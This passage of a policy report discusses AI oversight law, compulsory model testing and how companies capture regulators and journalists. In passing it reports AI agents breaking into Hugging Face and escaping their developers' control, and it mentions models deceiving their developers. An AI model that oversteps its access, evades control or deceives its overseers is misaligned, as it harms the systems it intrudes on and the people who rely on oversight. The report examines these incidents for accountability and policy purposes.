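Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published list of what the government tests for could show attackers which abilities it doesn't test, and companies could train their models on published test questions. But the government could withhold the tests and thresholds and still say who makes the decisions, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

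Government officials can learn about a model's abilities well before the public does. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity on 1 September and released the model two days later. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) states that new frontier models were going through secret reviews at the time. If Astra was one of them, some American officials could have known about its abilities for a month before its release, while a British hospital, a state legislator or a rival's safety team had two days' notice.

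Secrecy also makes the government's own knowledge less reliable. When AISI publishes a result, outside researchers can point out a poor test setup or a faulty comparison, as they have with company results, but they can't do that for a classified benchmark. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may have its own reasons to keep a newly discovered ability quiet.

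### What three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require AI companies to disclose some information that they could otherwise choose to withhold. These requirements mostly concern severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
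| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train | Broadly the same companies | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
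| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk tests | Similar documents | A summary of the training data |
| What only officials get | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documents on request |
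| Outside checking | Not required, but the company must describe any outside evaluators' role | Not required | Required in most cases by a voluntary code, not by the Act itself |
| Protection for staff | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers; requires an anonymous internal channel | State's general whistleblower law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

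In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. European companies and foreign ones that sell in Europe deal with the European Commission's AI Office. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance.

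SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Inflating a mathematics score would not break this rule, though it might break consumer or securities law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions later, which readers of a redacted METR report cannot count on being able to do.

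The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's SB 53, most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and another covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so California may not have been entitled to a report. The EU's code of practice would have been more likely to cover the break-in, because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, generally within five days.

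That code is optional, but signing it is a convenient way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. Signatories must send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate each of these models, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The public may see only a summary, if anything.

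European officials have much stronger powers than American ones. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. A fine that small works mainly by embarrassing the company. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to tell how it will use them.

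Whistleblower protections also differ between California and the EU. California's new rule covers employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks, and only when they report to certain people, such as the attorney general or a manager, rather than to a newspaper. It does not cover METR's staff at Anthropic, because embedded evaluators are not the company's employees. The EU directive also protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

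Federal officials may still challenge the state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to contest state AI rules in court, although the order does not itself invalidate any of them, as Baker Botts' *March 2026* explains. In spring 2026, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law. The duties California imposes apply until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

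### Should outside testing be compulsory?

A voluntary system lets the company stop cooperating when the results matter most. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. After AI agents escaped their developers' control in the summer, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory incident reports and powers to investigate.

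A law could also restrain the government. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review. Under such a law, the government would have had to defend the June shutdown of Anthropic's models with evidence.

Opponents worry about giving officials any power to block a model's release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the two disagreed about military uses of its models, so the risk is more than theoretical. Clear criteria and a right to go to court would reduce it. A law that required tests and published results, without giving anyone a veto, would remove much of it but would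 also leave the government unable to stop a release.

The delay would probably be a bigger burden on a leading company than the tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart, so a 30-day wait before each release would take up 40% of that interval unless the review ran alongside the company's own final checks. For a small company, the tests could be the bigger burden. If they cost $1 million per model, they would take 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but 10% for one with $10 million in revenue. A revenue threshold spares small companies this expense but could exempt one with a dangerous model.

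Every additional tester with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target, and a government that collects the details of many companies' models is an especially attractive one. But testers may also find a security flaw before a thief does, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

A compulsory system also needs people who can run the tests. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired none of the necessary experts and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals. Requiring tests by law could lead to long queues or superficial checks at a $10 million testing center. Congress could pay for more staff or let approved private evaluators do the work, though the second option would again raise the question of who chooses and pays them.

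In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

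David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, because it already has METR's staff inside and a law that made its competitors accept the same scrutiny would remove a disadvantage. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. Their support can suggest either that the danger is real or that the leading companies would all benefit from rules they can easily afford to follow, and it doesn't commit them to the details of the November plan.

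The plan might protect the leaders, depending on details that a bill would have to settle. The waiting period would hardly affect a start-up far behind the frontier, which would have no "much stronger" model to hold back. It would affect a newcomer about to overtake Anthropic. If the law compared each new model with the same company's previous one, the newcomer might have to wait even while it was still behind the leaders.

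## How dependence on a company becomes capture

When David Sacks called Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture", he presumably meant that a leading company wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford. The economist George Stigler described this kind of capture in 1971. Researchers now use the term more broadly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a law that is too weak, or no law at all, can also be capture.

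Reporters, researchers and evaluators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of a company they are supposed to oversee or inform the public about, even if they don't notice it.

### Error, agreement, bribery and capture

Suppose a reporter writes that a company's new model is the best in the world at programming. This is capture if the reporter knew of a poor result from an outside test and left it out because the company had been helpful and might be helpful again, even if nobody offered or asked for anything. It is bribery if the company paid for the claim, error if the reporter misread a chart, and agreement if the reporter tested the model against its rivals and reached the same conclusion as the company.

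Readers can tell dependence from capture by asking whether the reporter would have written the same thing without depending on the company. Steven Levy, who has covered technology for more than four decades, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that he did not think AI was overhyped. His reason was that anyone who uses the models can see that they do things computers could not do a few years ago. A critic might suspect capture because Levy often gets access to AI companies, but readers can check his reason without trusting him or the companies.

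Outsiders can seldom tell what motivates a reporter, but they can check whether the reporter's mistakes tend to favor the company. Honest mistakes should sometimes help the company and sometimes hurt it. If each serious mistake were equally likely to do either, the chance that at least nine out of ten would help the company is about 1%. Published corrections are a poor sample for this test, because companies complain about the mistakes that hurt them and rarely about the ones that help. An editor should instead pick old stories at random and check them.

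### Ready-made material

The communications scholar Oscar Gandy wrote in 1982 about "information subsidies", ready-made material that lowers the cost of reporting. An AI company's launch post gives a reporter the scores, a chart and quotations, while checking the scores independently could take days. A reporter with an hour to write uses the supplied material, so the story follows the company's choice of facts even if the reporter distrusts the company. A reader can detect this by comparing the story with the launch post and marking everything that came from somewhere else.

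The best evidence on these subsidies comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. It counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the research paper did.

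| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it when the press release had it | Share of news stories with it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Research on animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For claims about causes, Sumner and colleagues found that exaggeration was about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated press release, 81% compared with 18%. They report an odds ratio of 20, which is larger than the ratio of the percentages because it divides odds of 81 to 19 by odds of 18 to 82.

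The study shows only an association, since a striking paper might tempt the press officer and the reporter into the same exaggeration independently. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested for a cause with a randomised trial, in which nine British press offices sent in 312 press releases before publishing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive suggested main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, a suggested sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or an irrelevant change of wording. The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions.

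When press offices were offered claims that better matched the evidence, the share of news headlines that fitted the evidence rose from 52% to 56%, a small but statistically significant effect. The main claims in the stories improved by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the trial was unlikely to find a large effect, because many press offices had already become more careful and the groups of press releases ended up much alike.

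The results for the added sentence are more informative. About 40% of press releases contained such a sentence when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 17% otherwise. With the randomized groups combined, 20% of news stories included such a sentence if the press release had one, and fewer than 1% did if it had not. If press releases cause this difference, a 23-point increase in press releases with the sentence should raise the share of news stories with it by about 5 points. The trial found an increase from 10% to 15%. This match suggests that much of the association is causal, although an increase of that size could also be due to chance.

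Caution did not seem to reduce the press offices' coverage, since about 55% of press releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. An AI company has stronger reasons to exaggerate than a university, because it sells what it announces. But a technology reporter can often try the product, while a health reporter can't repeat a drug trial. The percentages may therefore be quite different for AI news.

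### Who speaks in AI coverage

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

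These figures predate ChatGPT. They show how often a company's announcement set the subject of a story, but not that companies had captured the reporters, since a story about a new product has to mention its maker.

A newer study, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), found that North American news about AI stressed caution more than news from other regions, though the difference shrank considerably after accounting for the negative tone of North American coverage in general. This is evidence against the idea that companies have secured friendly coverage. But the study measured tone, and a negative article can still depend entirely on a company for information. In April, for example, a reporter could have written a frightening story about Claude Mythos Preview using only Anthropic's documents.

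Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, thinks coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether products worked and whether people adopted them. By the time anyone can answer, she told Straight Arrow for *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, reporters have often moved on to the next release. Readers can treat a lack of follow-up as a second sign that an outlet depends on ready-made material, because if it covers every launch and never returns to one, the companies are deciding what it writes about.

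### Fear of losing access

A reporter who relies on interviews with a company's executives may drop a difficult question after seeing a colleague lose access over a harsh article, even if the company makes no threat. Readers don't notice because they never see the question. One sign of this is that the reporter asks harder questions of companies that grant no interviews. Another is that bad news about the company keeps appearing first in outlets without access.

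Levy's experience suggests the fear is reasonable. He wrote a book about Facebook with extensive access to the company. Afterwards, he recalls, Facebook told him he had done a fair job and that "no one will ever get this access again". He has not interviewed Mark Zuckerberg since. Levy thinks Zuckerberg no longer needs reporters, because podcast hosts will let him speak without pressing him. When a company has friendlier outlets available, it can ask more of the reporters it gives access to.

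Companies also supervise interviews more closely than they used to. Levy recalls visiting Microsoft in 1984 and speaking to its executives without a press officer in the room. *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide* (James, 2026) reports that an OpenAI publicist interrupted a podcast interview in October 2026 when Altman was asked about a woman who had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT. The interruption put pressure on the interviewer, but it also turned the question into a news story.

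### Money and licensing deals

A company's money can influence coverage even if the company gives no instructions. A newsroom that uses a company grant to hire people begins to plan on the grant being renewed. Managers then have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, and editors know it. Coverage that softens as the renewal date approaches would suggest this influence.

OpenAI is now the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts its cash grants to newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave, and says it also made other large gifts. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two organisations that distribute OpenAI's money. He would not refuse corporate money and has often seen editors resist their donors.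 But he says the grants matter far more to the newsrooms than to OpenAI, which could stop them at any time. Google and Facebook both supported news for a while and then largely withdrew.

A licensing deal differs from a gift because the publisher sells something the AI company wants. The Atlantic, Vox Media and Le Monde have all made such deals. Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI lets the company train a model on its articles, while its later agreement with the search company Perplexity does not allow training. Authors and publishers argue in court that AI companies already owe them money for past use of their work. A publisher that believes this has less reason to feel grateful for a deal than one that has received a gift.

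The publisher will still want a renewal, and it may also come to depend on the company for readers. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, reports that AI companies pay for and favour some outlets' work, use other outlets' work for free, and leave out those that block them. Such a company can affect both a publisher's income and its audience. IPPR wants the British government to help news organisations license their work collectively. Collective deals would also make it harder for a company to punish one newspaper for its coverage.

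None of this shows that licensing has changed what any newspaper writes. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing how coverage changed after each deal with how it changed over the same period at similar publishers that signed no deal. They would also have to account for publishers that are suing AI companies, since a lawsuit gives a newsroom an interest in making the company look bad. Levy, who sits on the council of the Authors Guild, did not vote on its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft because he writes about both companies.

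Research groups depend on companies for money too, as Epoch AI did when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and for a time kept it from naming its sponsor. Many academics also need the companies' computers to study large models. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them. Such support can shift the balance of published research without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers publish one paper a year each, and half of them favour light regulation. If a company gives 20 of that half enough money to publish twice as much, the share of papers favouring light regulation rises from 50% to 58%, even though every researcher is honest. The sign of this influence is a difference, across the whole field, between the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers.

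### Expertise, jobs and a shared outlook

Officials often need a company's help to understand its technology. The company sends experts, who answer questions and also suggest which questions matter. Soon the discussion centers on the company's measurements, and anyone without access to them struggles to take part. A former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An office can test its dependence by asking its staff to explain the best case against the company's position without calling the company. Staff who can't do this aren't yet able to judge that position.

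This kind of capture doesn't require bad intentions, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture in general need not be corrupt. Companies' expertise is also the main reason for officials to talk to them, and an office that refused would write worse rules.

Staff who move between government and industry create another route to capture. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may avoid making enemies there, and one who has already moved can call former colleagues. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A top aide to the US Senate leader Chuck Schumer became a Microsoft executive, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This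 may be a coincidence, because Microsoft was a natural guest. A stronger sign of capture would be a series of decisions in a company's favour in the months before an official joined it.

In 2013 the law professor James Kwak, writing about bank regulators before the financial crisis, described a subtler route that he called cultural capture. An official may come to share an industry's assumptions by identifying with its people, admiring their status or moving in the same social circles. Because the official sincerely holds these beliefs, outsiders can't easily distinguish them from conclusions reached by thinking the question through. The best sign of cultural capture is that the official tends to dismiss critics as people who have never built anything instead of answering their arguments.

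### What the studies of AI policy show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means influencing which problems officials discuss, for instance by presenting every safety rule as helping China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in 9. The media and the status of technology executives each came up in 7, and donations and gifts in only 4. In these experts' view, companies got more from framing the debate than from giving money to politicians.

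Most of the experts still did not think that US AI policy was captured. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, the kind of capture that Sacks alleged. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how companies can use an accusation of capture as an argument against any rule.

The interviews record what a small, non-random group of experts believed. They don't measure how much any of these methods changed a law, so they can't show causation or even an association. They were also conducted nearly three years ago, when the United States had no binding federal rules on general-purpose AI for companies to capture.

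*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common kinds were attempts to control the narrative, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law.

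The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but its figure of 249 is not a count of captured decisions. The articles covered events where companies were lobbying hard, so a random sample would probably contain fewer cases. Someone who argues that a rule would stifle innovation may not have captured anybody, and may be right about the rule.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

TBPN is a live talk show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former entrepreneurs, started it in 2024, and its guests have included Zuckerberg and Altman. On 2 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought the show.

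Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who led the purchase, promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Semafor that the agreement itself contains a commitment to editorial independence. Altman said he did not expect the hosts to go easier on the company. Coogan said on air that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live.

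The same announcement gave reasons for doubt. TBPN would report to Lehane, whose job includes defending OpenAI's interests in politics. Simo also said the team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show. The hosts would therefore be promoting the company while also interviewing people about it.

Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* reports that, before the sale, Altman had invested in Coogan's first company and had known him for about 13 years. TBPN had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and was aiming for $15 million in 2026, but it planned to wind down its advertising business under OpenAI. Semafor put the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions". At $200 million, OpenAI would have paid 40 times the expected 2025 advertising revenue, so it must have wanted the show for something other than that revenue. Without advertisers,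 the show depends on OpenAI for its whole budget.

OpenAI bought the TBPN podcast after a series of public relations stumbles, according to Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast*. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Michigan Public (2026) that media channels of this kind advance "the goals of their owners and sponsors". She also thought the purchase could backfire, because viewers may leave a show they see as a company's mouthpiece. Axios warned that executives from competing companies might also stop appearing on it.

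Hunt (2026) defended such purchases in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*. He runs media at HubSpot, a software company that has bought several publications. Hunt argues that audiences don't care who owns a show if they trust the people on it and the owner pays for quality. That may well be true, but an audience can trust coverage that isn't fair. Hunt himself thinks that the usual ways for a company to profit from a small audience make editorial independence hard to sustain.

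The programme has kept its format since the April sale. Seven months later, Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) still described a three-hour daily show and explained how public relations staff could pitch to it. No published study seems to have compared its coverage before and after the sale, so nobody has shown whether the hosts became gentler with OpenAI.

A researcher could test whether the show has become less critical of OpenAI by sampling segments about the company from both periods and having people who don't know the dates count the critical questions. If the share of segments with criticism fell from 30% to 20%, the researcher would need about 290 segments from each period for a good chance of detecting the drop. With 15 hours of airtime a week, the show has probably produced enough. The researcher should do the same for a similar show that no AI company owns, because the news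 about OpenAI may have changed too. Counting guests from Anthropic and Google would also help.

Until someone does this, viewers should treat TBPN like any other channel OpenAI owns. The show is still good evidence of what executives said on it, but if the hosts don't ask a hard question, viewers shouldn't conclude that there was none to ask.

### Reporters paid by AI's critics

Advocacy groups and foundations also pay for coverage of AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, most of them early in their careers, to work for several months at outlets such as Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to Anthropic.

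In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had legally threatened nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection.

People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the center never directs coverage and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before taking on reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had ended a Tarbell placement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

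OpenAI was right that readers should have been told that a donor to the reporter's programme appeared in the story, and NBC should have included the note from the start. But OpenAI's complaint did not concern the accuracy of the reporting, and a conflict of interest does not by itself make reporting inaccurate. Tani found that fellows had written some positive stories about AI and some that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which counts against a simple bias in the donors' favour.

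The same questions apply to company money and critics' money.

| | TBPN | Licensing deals | OpenAI's newsroom grants | Tarbell fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the stories | The hosts, according to OpenAI | The publisher | The newsroom | The host newsroom |
| What the payer could take away | The whole budget | Some income, and perhaps readers | A grant | A temporary reporter's salary |
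| A sign of capture | Gentler questions for OpenAI than before the sale | Softer coverage as renewal approaches | Many stories on using AI and few on its maker | Groups close to the donors escape criticism |

TBPN is far more exposed than the other three. Tarbell's donors have much less control over the newsrooms, but they may influence which young reporters enter the field and what they consider important. They could also push coverage in a direction that suits the companies, because a donor who fears powerful AI has a reason to welcome reports that a model is dangerously capable, and a company may want people to believe the same thing. An editor should check a fellow's alarming story about a new model as carefully as a favorable one.

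### Why access often fails to buy silence

Many reporters with good access publish things that companies dislike. When Microsoft invited Levy in for a story about its recovery, he also asked for interviews about its alleged anticompetitive behaviour and covered the subject in the article. He thinks such material made the whole article more credible, which would give the company a reason to tolerate it. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described some outlets as "super anti-tech".

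Reporters can also work without access. After the US Defense Department restricted journalists' access to the Pentagon, Columbia Journalism Review found that they still managed to do essential reporting. In AI, some of the most useful checks came from people who didn't need the company's cooperation, such as the developer who tried to compile Cursor's browser and the users who compared Meta's released Llama 4 with the version on LMArena.

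Competitors are another check. A researcher at Google DeepMind publicly questioned OpenAI's Olympiad grading, and researchers at Cohere helped reveal how many private variants Meta had tested. A rival is harder to win over than a reporter because it has its own experts and a reason to look for mistakes. Rivals are obviously biased, so their criticism is most useful when others can check it. They are also less likely to expose practices they share, such as leaving test settings out of their reports.

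These examples show that dependence does not always lead to capture, but not how often it does, because no one can count the stories that were dropped out of caution.

### Safeguards, and whether they work

A newsroom can keep the people who negotiate grants and licences away from decisions about AI coverage. It can also have an editor without company contacts read each launch story, and schedule a follow-up when the reporter files the original. Tofel advises newsrooms to name the AI company that supplied the money as well as the organisation that passed it on.

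Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict, but it doesn't remove the newsroom's financial incentive. The evidence for improving the source material is somewhat better. The trial by Adams and colleagues found a small causal effect on headlines, and *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that universities' press releases became more careful after the 2014 study. The study may have helped, but a change over time does not prove that it did. An AI company could similarly improve its launch posts by putting the test setup next to each score.

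A research group should have several funders and a written right to publish, including the right to name its sponsors. A group that loses a funder supplying a tenth of its budget can cut costs, but one that loses a funder supplying most of it may have to close, and its staff know this when they write about that funder. The strongest evidence for changing who pays comes from Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more honestly after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. A common fund for AI evaluators could work the same way if companies paid into it without choosing who received the money.

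A public office can hire its own specialists, publish its meetings with companies and require a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry they oversaw. Waiting periods can, however, discourage the specialists a government most needs. The office should also hear from outsiders before it drafts a rule, since one expert told Wei and colleagues that the early framing may matter most. Most of the experts they consulted doubted that transparency alone would do much, though one thought that strictly enforced American disclosure laws for lobbyists had worked. Many saw no targeted remedy for cultural capture, and the usual suggestions, such as hiring people from varied backgrounds, remain largely untested in AI policy.

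An office could test with little effort whether company briefings sway its specialists. For each new system card, it could choose two specialists at random, send one to the company's briefing and have the other read only the document and outside test results. Both would write down their conclusions before talking to each other. If the specialists who attended were consistently more favourable after twenty system cards, their supervisor could compare the reasons they gave. New facts that outsiders could confirm would show that the briefings were useful. If the specialists had no such facts, the office should require a written first assessment before anyone attends a briefing.
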